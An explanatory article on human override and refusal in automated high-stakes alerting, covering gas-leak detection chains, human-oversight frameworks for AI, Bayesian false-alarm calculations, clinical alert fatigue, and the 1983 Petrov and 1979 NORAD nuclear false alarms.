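# Human override and the capacity to refuse in automated high-stakes decisions

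## How an automated decision runs from sensor to action, and where people can intervene

A human override is an act by which a person stops, reverses or replaces what an automated system would otherwise do. Designers build overrides into systems that monitor for rare and dangerous events, such as missile attacks, aircraft on a collision course, failures in chemical plants and fraudulent payments. These systems raise an alert, a signal that the event is happening or about to happen, and some then act without waiting for a person. A false alarm is an alert when the event is not happening. A miss is a real event that produces no alert, or whose alert someone dismisses. A person can use an override to correct these errors, but may also introduce new ones.

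### The five steps

A gas-leak alarm at a chemical plant or on an oil platform is a small-scale example of the whole sequence. Five stages lead from the escaping gas to the closed valve: sensing, classification, assessment, decision and execution.

A sensor turns something physical into a reading, which can be wrong before any software handles it. *Fire and Gas Detection*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists low sunlight, fog and reflections among the things that disturb many detectors, though newer models overcome the problem. Swansea University's *Monitoring Detection Ventilation and Alarms Control Measure* (2024) adds swings in temperature, pressure or humidity, other gases, and slow sensor drift. Detectors also miss real gas. HSE cites eight years of older offshore data in which detection worked for only about 60% of hydrocarbon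 releases.

Classification puts the reading into a category, usually by comparing it with a threshold. For flammable gas, engineers often express the threshold as a share of the lower explosive limit, the smallest concentration in air that will ignite. HSE's *Leak / gas detection* gives 25% of that limit as the setting for detectors on lift trucks. A lower threshold detects a leak sooner but causes more false alarms. If a person has to respond, the threshold also determines how much time they have. *A risk-based approach to identifying the location of fire and gas detectors* (Buchanan and McKay, 2018), which describes the standard for a large plant at Grangemouth in Scotland, recommends a level that leaves the operator enough time to respond effectively.

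Assessment establishes whether the leak is real, how big it is, and who is near it. A machine can do part of this by "voting". Det-Tronics (2025), a detector maker, describes an arrangement in which one detector in alarm notifies people and two or more trigger automatic action. People can also assess the alert, and HSE expects a plant to have procedures for confirming that a release has occurred.

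In the decision stage, the system selects a response, which may be to sound the evacuation alarm, start the water sprays, shut down the plant or do nothing. In the execution stage, it carries out that response, for example by closing valves, stopping pumps and cutting the power.

Either a person or the system can make the decision. Buckland (1992), in *The Use of Fire and Gas Detection Systems*, calls the first arrangement manual and the second executive, the trade's word for automatic. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* describes the manual chain: a sensor, an alarm, an operator who responds, and an output element, such as a valve, that the operator works directly or indirectly. In this chain, the valve does not move unless the operator acts.

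Buckland argued that too much is expected of operators in this position, who may have imprecise information and too little time to do everything the emergency requires. The public inquiry into Piper Alpha, the North Sea platform that exploded and burned in 1988, listed poor integration of gas detection with emergency shutdown among the deficiencies. Using a four-level reliability scale then in draft, Buckland suggested, as an illustration not based on measurements, that a safety system might reach level 2 if a person closes its valves and level 4, the highest, if they close automatically. The argument against automatic closure is the cost of shutting down a plant for a leak that does not exist. Buckland named the difficulty of balancing that cost against early detection as one reason operators had kept their detection and shutdown systems separate.

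### What a person can do to the chain

A person can intervene at several points in this chain and with different powers. The table shows how each kind of intervention applies to the gas plant's operator.

| Intervention | Where it acts | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Between decision and execution | Confirms a shutdown that the system proposes | The plant keeps running |
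| Veto | Between decision and execution | Cancels a shutdown during its countdown, with no power to order one | The plant shuts down |
| Stop | During execution | Halts a shutdown that has already begun | The shutdown runs to its end |
| Take over | From decision onwards | Switches to manual control and works the valves | The system stays in control |
| Decline to pass on | Assessment | Judges the alert false and does not send it to the manager who can order a shutdown | The alert goes no further |

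Approval and veto overlap more than they appear to in the table. A veto is the power to block an action but not to start one, and an operator who can only accept or reject the system's proposals has that same power. They differ in effort, because an approver can block a shutdown by doing nothing, while an operator facing a countdown has to act before it ends.

Declining to pass on an alert is a form of refusal, which is a person's decision not to take, or not to pass on, the step that the system or procedure calls for. The Soviet officer who reported a missile warning to his superiors as false in 1983 refused in this sense, as does an operator who is instructed to press the shutdown button at every alarm and leaves it alone. An operator who cancels an automatic shutdown overrides the system. The difference matters to designers because an override needs a control that works on the machine,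 while a refusal needs a process that cannot continue without the person. An engineer who automates the operator's step therefore removes the chance to refuse, perhaps without noticing, and has to build an override if anyone is still to be able to intervene.

### In the loop, on the loop, and what silence does

Policy documents usually describe these arrangements by the human's position relative to "the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes White House policy that forbids federal agencies from using AI intended to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. But according to DiNapoli, "in the loop" generally means only that a human is directly involved to some degree.

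In the narrower and more helpful usage, a system with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop acts unless somebody stops it. The two differ in what the system does if the person does nothing in the time allowed. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on autonomous weapons applied "on the loop" to robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them.

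Suppose a gas detector raises an alert at two identically staffed plants, and the operator at each has sixty seconds to press "shut down" or "keep running". If the timer expires, the first plant keeps running and the second shuts down. This difference matters only when the operator doesn't press a button, perhaps because they are on the telephone, busy with six other alarms, or unconscious from the gas. The first plant will then keep feeding the leak if it is real, and the second will lose production if the alarm is false. Whoever chose what happens when the timer expires has therefore chosen which of these errors can occur when the operator fails to respond.

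One installation can use both defaults. Under the voting rule that Det-Tronics describes, one detector in alarm calls in a person, and two trigger the automatic response. An alarm with two thresholds can work similarly. Swansea University describes a lower first level that serves as a warning and a higher second level that starts the emergency response.

The time a person has to intervene matters as much as whether the system acts or waits by default. A sixty-second veto window and a half-second one occupy the same place on a diagram, but a person has much less chance to use the shorter one. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop, even if nominally on it. Requiring approval doesn't guarantee human control either if the person approves everything.

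*Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, warns that many people who use the phrase "in the loop" never define it. The gas plant's operator may approve every shutdown but have had no part in choosing the threshold, which an engineer set years before. That operator is in the loop for the decision but not for classification. A person's power over an automated system depends on which step it applies to, how long the person has to act, and what happens when that time runs out.

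### When the power is real

An override requires more than a button, a timer and a job title. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by an interdisciplinary group of German researchers (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), gives the fullest account of what else is needed. Starting from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, they argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

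The first is causal power, the power "to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". What this requires depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking and report the fault. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an organisation that ignores the person's actions by default. Unattractive options still count, so a button that halts a whole production line gives the person who can press it causal power, even if the halt is expensive.

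A person has epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They have to know, though not perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do.

Self-control means that the person can choose any course of action open to them and follow through with it. Exhaustion and drugs can take it away, and so can the job. For example, supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Acting quickly does not by itself remove self-control. Under this definition, a worker who slams the stop button by reflex is still self-controlled.

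The last condition is that the person has "intentions that are fitting for their role". They must want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. An operator can therefore consider the cost of a shutdown and still meet this condition, but might not meet it if their bonus depends on uninterrupted production. The paper's example is a hiring manager who must correct unfairness in an automated ranking and also invite only the strongest candidates, two duties that can conflict.

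On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that a firm that gives an operator a button that doesn't work, or a screen that can't be read, cannot hold that operator morally responsible for the explosion.

Sterz and colleagues reached the conditions by argument rather than experiment, and they did not specify how much of each is enough. They left "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose, because a hospital and a car factory need different things. Someone judging an override can reject it for failing any one of the four conditions, but cannot use them to establish that it will work when needed.

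### Oversight before and after the alert

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places the operator, described so far as facing a single alert, within a larger organisation. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and draws on Sterz and colleagues without adopting their list. The framework ties monitoring to the knowledge a person needs and intervention to causal power, and adds its own preconditions for each. To monitor, the person must have the right information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person must be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both papers, so agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation.

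On one definition, human oversight is a deliberate effort to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a person present is not enough.

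The framework has at least three layers of oversight, which Gaube and colleagues illustrate with a hospital that uses AI to read scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In the systemic layer, a designer watches for a decline in the model's performance over many patients and eventually retrains it. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties and can order retraining based on patient reports. At the gas plant, the operator on shift works in the real-time layer. An engineer who reads the log of false alarms and moves a badly placed detector works in the systemic layer. HSE asks for this kind of work when it tells plants to investigate false alarms and change the system so that operators keep their confidence in it. An HSE inspector works in the compliance layer. The layers matter for overrides because an operator who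 cancels the same false alarm every foggy morning is making up for a fault that only the engineer can remove.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the one before. Handover means that a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, which requires understanding the situation well enough to do so safely. Error detection means noticing that the system's output is wrong and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means correcting the wrong outputs and leaving the right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together outperform either alone. An operator who cancels every shutdown would cancel the necessary ones along with the false ones, which has the same effect as disconnecting the detector.

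Designers often promise that adding a person will create synergy between human and machine. Sterz and colleagues report that critics find little evidence that anyone can yet achieve this reliably. They also cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. They tried their framework's template for documenting oversight on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, using the template revealed that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. But they did not measure whether using it improved oversight, so the framework does not settle the question.

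### Knowing the situation only through the machine

The main obstacle to catching the machine's errors, and to the person and machine doing better together than either would alone, is the person's limited view of the situation. An organisation adds a person because the machine can be wrong, but very often that person can see the situation only through the machine's own output.

Suppose fog has pushed a detector's reading over the threshold, and the operator's screen shows only the reading, the threshold and a red light. The operator can catch a classification mistake, such as a threshold set too low, and can object that the decision is disproportionate, but cannot catch the sensing mistake without something to check the reading against. A second operator with the same information would have the same problem, and a vote between two detectors of the same type would not help if the fog has reached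 both. In general, a person can correct errors only in the steps after the point in the chain where they get their information. A missed detection is even harder to catch, because no light alerts the operator to check.

The operator lacks independent evidence, meaning information about the event that does not come through the sensor, software or display that raised the alert. Such evidence may come from a detector that works on a different principle. HSE has promoted combining acoustic detectors, which pick up the sound of a leak, with infrared ones, which detect the gas once it accumulates. Its stated purpose was earlier and fuller detection, but the acoustic detectors also give the operator a reading that is unaffected by fog in an infrared beam.

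Direct access to the raw material also helps, but checking it takes time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists twenty minutes to check the marks an AI system had awarded to 82 student answers, or about fifteen seconds an answer. The participants had the answers and a model solution, so they could judge each mark without relying on the system. Many tried to check every answer, which amounted to redoing the marking, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

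On a gas plant, checking an alarm can endanger staff as well as take time. The most convincing independent evidence might be a reading from a technician who walks to the spot with a handheld meter, but if the alarm is true, the technician will be walking into the gas. The Grangemouth standard that Buchanan and McKay describe requires a response that does not expose staff to greater danger from the vapour.

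## Working out how likely an alert is to be false

The right response to a leak alarm may be to send a technician towards the suspected leak, shut the plant down at once or carry on, depending partly on how likely the alarm is to be false. A designer can estimate this with a short calculation before deciding where to put an override. When the event is rare, most alerts are usually false, even if the detector is accurate.

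### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Two rates describe a detector's accuracy. The hit rate is the share of real events that produce an alert; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of occasions without an event that still produce an alert. Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity" and replace the false-alarm rate with "specificity", the share of occasions without an event that produce no alert. An operator who sees a red light needs to know the probability that the alert is false, which neither rate gives.

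Readings from real leaks overlap with those from fog or sensor drift, so lowering the detection threshold to catch weaker leaks also causes more false alarms. Reducing missed leaks and false alarms at the same time requires a better sensor or more evidence.

Hospital data show the trade-off between catching more cases and avoiding false alarms. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the Epic Sepsis Model version 2. Every fifteen minutes, this software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With the threshold at 25, it caught 67% of cases among patients over 69 and had a false-alarm rate of 32%. Among patients under 34, the same threshold caught only 35% of cases, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

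Designers of safety systems usually choose a low alert threshold because they fear misses more than false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) calls this the fail-safe approach and identifies it as the cause of the many false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces. Missile warning has the same difficulty. The satellites look for the heat of a rocket motor, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US Senators Hart and Goldwater to the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the balance between missing a launch and overloading the system "a continuing problem".

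### From the two rates to a probability

Bayes' rule combines the two rates with the base rate, which is how often the real event occurs among all the occasions on which the system looks for it. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

probability that an alert is real = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose one signal in 10,000 comes from a real event, and the detector has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of a million signals, 100 are real, and 99 of those raise an alert. The other 999,900 are harmless, but 1% of them, or 9,999, also raise an alert. So 9,999 of the 10,098 alerts, or about 99%, are false, even though the detector classifies 99% of all signals correctly.

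With the same figures, an engineer would improve the alerts more by reducing false alarms than by raising the hit rate. A perfect hit rate would add one real alert per million signals and leave the probability that an alert is real at about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that probability to 9%.

The rule closely matches real data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the same sepsis software on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site to give a hit rate of 60%. In the table, the fifth column applies Bayes' rule to their rounded figures, and the last column shows their measured values. The small differences are due to rounding.

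| Health system | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are real, calculated | Alerts that are real, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 60% | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 60% | 12% | 25% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 60% | 6% | 27% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 4% | 22% | 20% |

Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, but Michigan's alerts were less reliable because its false-alarm rate was about four times as high. A hospital that used another's figures would misjudge how reliable its own alerts are, even if both ran the same software.

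How likely an alert is to be false also depends on whether you count hospital visits or individual scores. The table counts each visit once, however many scores the patient received. When Wong and colleagues counted each score above the threshold separately, sepsis followed within four hours only 2% to 4% of the time. Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for every true one when they counted by hospital stay, and about 24 when they counted by individual prediction. Doctors see alerts one at a time, so counting by prediction is closer to what they experience. A designer has to choose the unit first and then use it for all three rates.

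### What a second sensor adds

Bayes' rule is easier to apply repeatedly in the form of odds. In the worked example, the odds of a real event start at 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies them by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 99, which brings them to about 1 to 101. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also raises an alert, the odds rise by another factor of 99, to 99 to 101, or a probability of about 50%. If the second sensor stays silent, the odds fall by a factor of 99 and return exactly to the base rate.

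The jump to 50% depends on the two sensors being independent. If half of the first sensor's false alarms come from fog that also sets off the second, agreement between them raises the probability from 1% to only about 2%.

The US missile-warning system tries to get independent evidence by measuring two different things. Satellites detect the heat of the missile's motor, and ground radars later track the missile itself. Hart and Goldwater describe this pairing as a fundamental feature of the design and an important cross-check on ambiguous data. It protects against a misleading heat reading, but not against a fault in equipment that handles data from both the satellites and the radars.

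### When a doubtful alert justifies action

An alert that is 99% likely to be false may still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, L_false the loss from acting when it is not, and L_miss the loss from failing to act when it is. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L_false, and not acting has an expected loss of *p* × L_miss. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

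act if *p* > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

Suppose an unnecessary shutdown costs a gas plant £200,000 and an unchecked leak costs £50 million. The plant should shut down whenever *p* is above 0.4%, so a single alert, which puts *p* at 1%, is enough. If the leak would cost only £5 million, the threshold rises to 3.8%. A single alert is then not enough, but two independent alerts, which put *p* at 50%, are.

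L_miss covers only the harm that acting would have averted. If the shutdown valve is too slow to prevent an explosion, closing it averts little harm and so requires more confidence that the alert is true. L_false should include indirect harms, such as the danger of restarting a plant and the operators' loss of trust in the next alarm.

The rule also helps to decide what the system should do if nobody responds in time. Without the operator's judgement, *p* depends on the sensors alone. The plant where a leak would cost £50 million should therefore shut down when its timer expires, and the plant where it would cost £5 million should keep running until a second detector also indicates a leak.

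Each possible response has its own L_false and so its own probability threshold. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memorandum from the US defence secretary to the president, gives an example. American bombers had once stayed in the air with nuclear weapons aboard. By 1980 they waited on the ground, where a missile could destroy them, so their alert status had to go up on any missile warning, however unlikely it might look afterwards. Starting the engines on a false alert wastes some fuel and sleep. A very low probability of a real attack is therefore enough to justify starting them, but it is far too low to justify launching a weapon.

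### When to wait for more evidence

Often a third choice is available, because better evidence will arrive in a few minutes. Waiting can save the cost of a needless response. It also lets a real event do more damage in the meantime, and the new evidence may wrongly clear a real event. Let D be the extra damage that the delay causes if the event is real, and let *h* and *f* now be the hit rate and false-alarm rate of the new evidence. Waiting, and then following the evidence, beats acting at once if:

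(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × L_false > *p* × [*h* × D + (1 − *h*) × L_miss]

The left side is the expected saving from needless shutdowns that the evidence prevents, and the right side is the expected harm from delay and from wrongly standing down. At the plant with the £50 million leak, after one alert and with a second independent reading on its way, the left side is about £196,000. The expected harm from a mistaken all-clear is about £5,000, so waiting is worthwhile unless the delay would add more than about £20 million to the damage from a real leak. A delay probably wouldn't add that much for a small leak in the open air, but it might for gas drifting towards a furnace.

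Evidence that cannot change the decision is not worth waiting for. Suppose two detectors at this plant already agree, so that *p* is about 50%. If a third detector stayed silent, *p* would fall back to 1%, which is still above the plant's shutdown threshold of 0.4%. The operator should therefore shut down immediately, because the decision would be the same whatever the third reading was.

When *p* starts below the bar, however, the alternative to waiting is to dismiss the alert, and checking again takes little more than attention. The plant with the £5 million leak should keep running and keep checking, as long as the result will come while a shutdown can still help.

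That last condition is hard to meet in missile warning. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes and that of a submarine's missile at less, and radars detect a missile minutes after satellites do. A reversible precaution can make D smaller. Once the bomber crews have started their engines, a few more minutes of checking put fewer aircraft at risk.

Doctors have more time, but not an unlimited amount. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) cites an estimate that mortality from sepsis rises by about 8% with each hour of delayed treatment. Physician's Weekly describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can return "indeterminate" and wait for more data. Its developers reported 75% to 85% fewer false alarms. The model set aside 20% of episodes without sepsis in this way, but also 8% of patients who did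 have it, and those patients bear the risk of delayed treatment.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The gas plant's engineer can estimate the inputs from maintenance logs and repair bills, and a moderate error in them rarely changes the answer. For a nuclear attack, the base rate is unknown because no such attack has happened, and both losses are too large to compare with any confidence.

After two independent alerts of the quality used above, the probability that the attack is real is about 50% if the base rate is 1 in 10,000, 1% if it is 1 in a million, and 99% if it is 1 in 100, which someone might believe during a crisis. The threshold for responding also varies, depending on how bad each error is. It is 9% if failing to respond to a real attack is ten times as bad as responding to a false one, 50% if the two are equally bad, and 91% if responding to a false one is ten times as bad.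 Two careful people can therefore apply the same rule with defensible numbers and give opposite orders.

A plant that follows the rule through hundreds of alarms can expect to come out ahead on average, but someone deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons doesn't get hundreds of tries. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, asked what might have happened if the American computer faults had occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* discusses his question. Officers have good reason to raise the base rate during a crisis, but they can't know by how much.

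Past false alarms are some evidence of how likely a new alert is to be false. When the US warning system detected something in 1979 and 1980, duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" to evaluate it. If the commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater report how many of these conferences were held.

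| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

No missile attack conference had ever taken place when they reported in October 1980.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences did not start with a detection, so the table does not simply show people filtering thousands of detections down to four serious ones. In November 1979, someone inadvertently fed simulated attack data into NORAD's computer, and on 3 June 1980 a faulty chip produced false missile counts. Real objects prompted the other two conferences: a decaying rocket body in October 1979, and four missiles launched from the Kuril Islands during a Soviet exercise in March 1980. Reaching the higher level also did not always mean greater alarm. The duty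 officer called the June conference to end the incident, and a nearly identical alert three days later stayed below that level, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Even the false-alarm rate is hard to calculate from these records, since it depends on what the sensors are supposed to detect. Brown counted 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. An alert for one of these counts as false only if the sensors are supposed to detect attacks rather than launches, and officers could usually dismiss it quickly because the missile was heading elsewhere. Equipment faults are even harder to count because nobody kept records of them before June 1980. NORAD spokesmen guessed that computers or communications gear produced false data two or three times a year.

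A long run of false alerts is weaker evidence that the next one is false than it seems. If 147 possible threats all turn out to be harmless, and they are a fair sample of alerts of that kind, we can be 95% confident only that no more than about 2% of such alerts are real. A 2% chance might be low enough to ignore for a gas alarm, but it is not reassuring when the alert is for a nuclear attack. The next alert may also come during a crisis of a kind that the sample did not include.

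### How frequent false alarms change the response

The calculations so far assume that people judge each alert on its merits, but their responses also depend on the alerts they have already seen. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites experiments in which frequent false alarms reduced operators' trust, slowed their reactions and made them less likely to respond, a pattern psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

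The effect of false alarms on compliance varies a good deal between experiments. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) tested how well people spotted road hazards with warning sounds. False alarms seemed to reduce compliance, but participants ignored the sounds whether reliability was high or low. The paper also cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed much the same as false alarms became more common. In one of them, false alarms helped, because people who had stopped relying on the system were less affected when it missed something.

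The largest body of evidence from real work comes from hospitals. In medical papers, a doctor who dismisses an alert and carries on "overrides" it, which is closer to a refusal in the sense used here. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, pooled studies of warnings about drugs that interact badly. Clinicians dismissed 79.8% of these warnings, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Pharmaceutical Press describes an earlier study of more than 611,000 allergy alerts at two US hospitals, where the dismissal rate rose to about 88% over ten years.

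A high dismissal rate can come from good judgement or from "alert fatigue", meaning that exhausted clinicians have stopped paying proper attention. Many writers take such figures as proof of fatigue, but the base rate suggests more caution. If only 14.5% of sepsis alerts are real, as Tuttle and colleagues found when counting by hospital stay, a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would dismiss 85.5% of them. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found a stated method for measuring fatigue in only one. They recommend looking for a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

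Clinicians' reasons for dismissing alerts support this caution. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians dismissed 60% of the alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement and so were waiting for better evidence. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Clinicians dismissed 37% of these warnings overall, but 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before. Past tolerance is relevant, though it doesn't prove that the next dose is safe.

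Narrowly aimed alerts can do much better. Clinicians bypassed an alert about antibiotics for sinusitis 58 of the 3,037 times it fired, according to *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), and the share of patients who received the best treatment rose from 7% to 30%. How firmly an alert interrupts also matters. At the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), the system intercepted 97% of prescriptions that set off a mandatory alert, 54% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder.

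Recent work on sepsis alerts relies more on interviews than on counts. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians rarely found these alerts accurate or informative. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024), clinicians dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment or arrived when they were busy with something urgent. They also dismissed alerts when they were already checking the patient for sepsis, and these alerts may have been correct even though they added nothing.

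How often people respond to real alerts is what matters to the system's designer. If doctors dismissed 80% of sepsis alerts regardless of whether they were true, the model's 62% hit rate in the study by Tuttle and colleagues would fall to about 12% in practice. Lowering the alert threshold can therefore produce more misses overall. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real events and operators respond to 90% of its true alerts, so 81% of real events get a response. If a lower threshold raises the hit rate to 99% but the extra false alarms cut the response rate to 60%, only 59% of real events get a response.

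Wong and colleagues recommend silencing strategies to reduce the load of repeated alerts on staff. Tuttle and colleagues tested this idea on past data from one hospital system by muting the software for eight hours after each alert. Muting lowered the software's score for ranking patients from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They think the likely explanation is that patients who develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then silences a later true one.

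## False alarms that people declined to act on

Hospital dismissal rates summarise thousands of alerts, but they do not show how any one clinician decided. A few nuclear false alarms left enough documents and testimony to trace what the officers saw on the display, what they could check, and what the rules required them to do next. The officers held back for different reasons, and a reason that worked in one case would have failed in another.

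### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had overnight command of Serpukhov-15, the bunker where Soviet officers monitored their early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The system reported one American missile, then four more. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) draws on Petrov's later interviews to describe what he did.

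Petrov's duty was to report an incoming strike so that Soviet leaders could order a counter-strike, and he was sure that nobody would have contradicted his report. He doubted the alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles, though he also spoke of a gut feeling. He told the Washington Post that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles", since the other side would destroy them in return. In other interviews he recalled that colleagues watching for missiles by other means had seen none, although the rules gave priority to the computer's reading. He judged the alarm false, then waited about 23 minutes, until the missiles would have landed, to learn whether he was right. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off cloud tops.

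The count of five missiles came from the same satellite system as the alarm, so it was not independent evidence. Petrov compared the system's output with what he knew about war. A fault was much more likely than a real attack to look like five missiles, so the small number lowered the odds that the attack was real. But this inference depends on a guess about American plans, because a small opening strike against command posts would have looked much the same.

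Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Sweeney writes that Petrov decided not to notify his superiors. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russia's nuclear forces who accepts Petrov's own account, says Petrov called the command centre above his and insisted that the alarm was false. Both can be true if Sweeney means only that Petrov never reported an attack.

According to Podvig, the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command once it classified the signal as a launch, so Petrov could not have stopped it by staying silent. The satellites' designers were particularly proud that computers, not people, made that assessment. Petrov therefore had no veto and could only tell his superiors, who were already receiving the alarm, that he believed it was false.

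People disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders, told of an attack and given only minutes to decide, would have retaliated. The tension of that autumn makes this more plausible. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people aboard, and in November Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack.

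Podvig thinks retaliation was very unlikely. At least three command centres ranked above Petrov's: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that officers at some level would have recognised the alarm as false. He also argues that the Soviet Union had no policy of launch on warning, meaning firing nuclear missiles before any enemy warhead has landed. Its forces planned to absorb an attack and strike back with whatever survived. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate but launched nothing. During the 1980s the Soviet Union was working towards an option to launch while an attack was still in progress, but that too would have required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first.

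Podvig's case is the more specific of the two. Anyone who believes that Petrov prevented a nuclear war has to explain why leaders would have bypassed a procedure that required detonations first. But Podvig describes how the organisation planned to behave, and plans can't establish how frightened leaders would have behaved, which is the subject of Blair's claim. Podvig agrees that nobody knows what would have followed if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the alarm, and that Petrov didn't know either.

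Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then interrogated him repeatedly and eventually reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. He came to believe that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack.

### A simulated attack on live displays, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live warning system at NORAD. Petrov's reasoning would not have helped the American officers on duty, because their displays showed an attack of a believable size. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the pattern as unmistakably that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

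NORAD's system automatically sent its warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, so they were all displaying the same data from the same source. The warning's appearance at several centres at once made a local fault seem unlikely, but it was very weak evidence against one.

Officers at some of these centres did have independent evidence. The satellites and certain radars sent data directly to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded President Carter a report from the defence secretary, Harold Brown. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's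 display showed more than 200 on their way. The officers needed to know that the sensors were working, because a broken sensor would also have shown nothing.

The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. Under White House procedures, the call would have moved straight to that higher level if NORAD had reported medium or high confidence. According to Brown, the participants decided in less than six minutes that the attack was not real and did not bring in the president.

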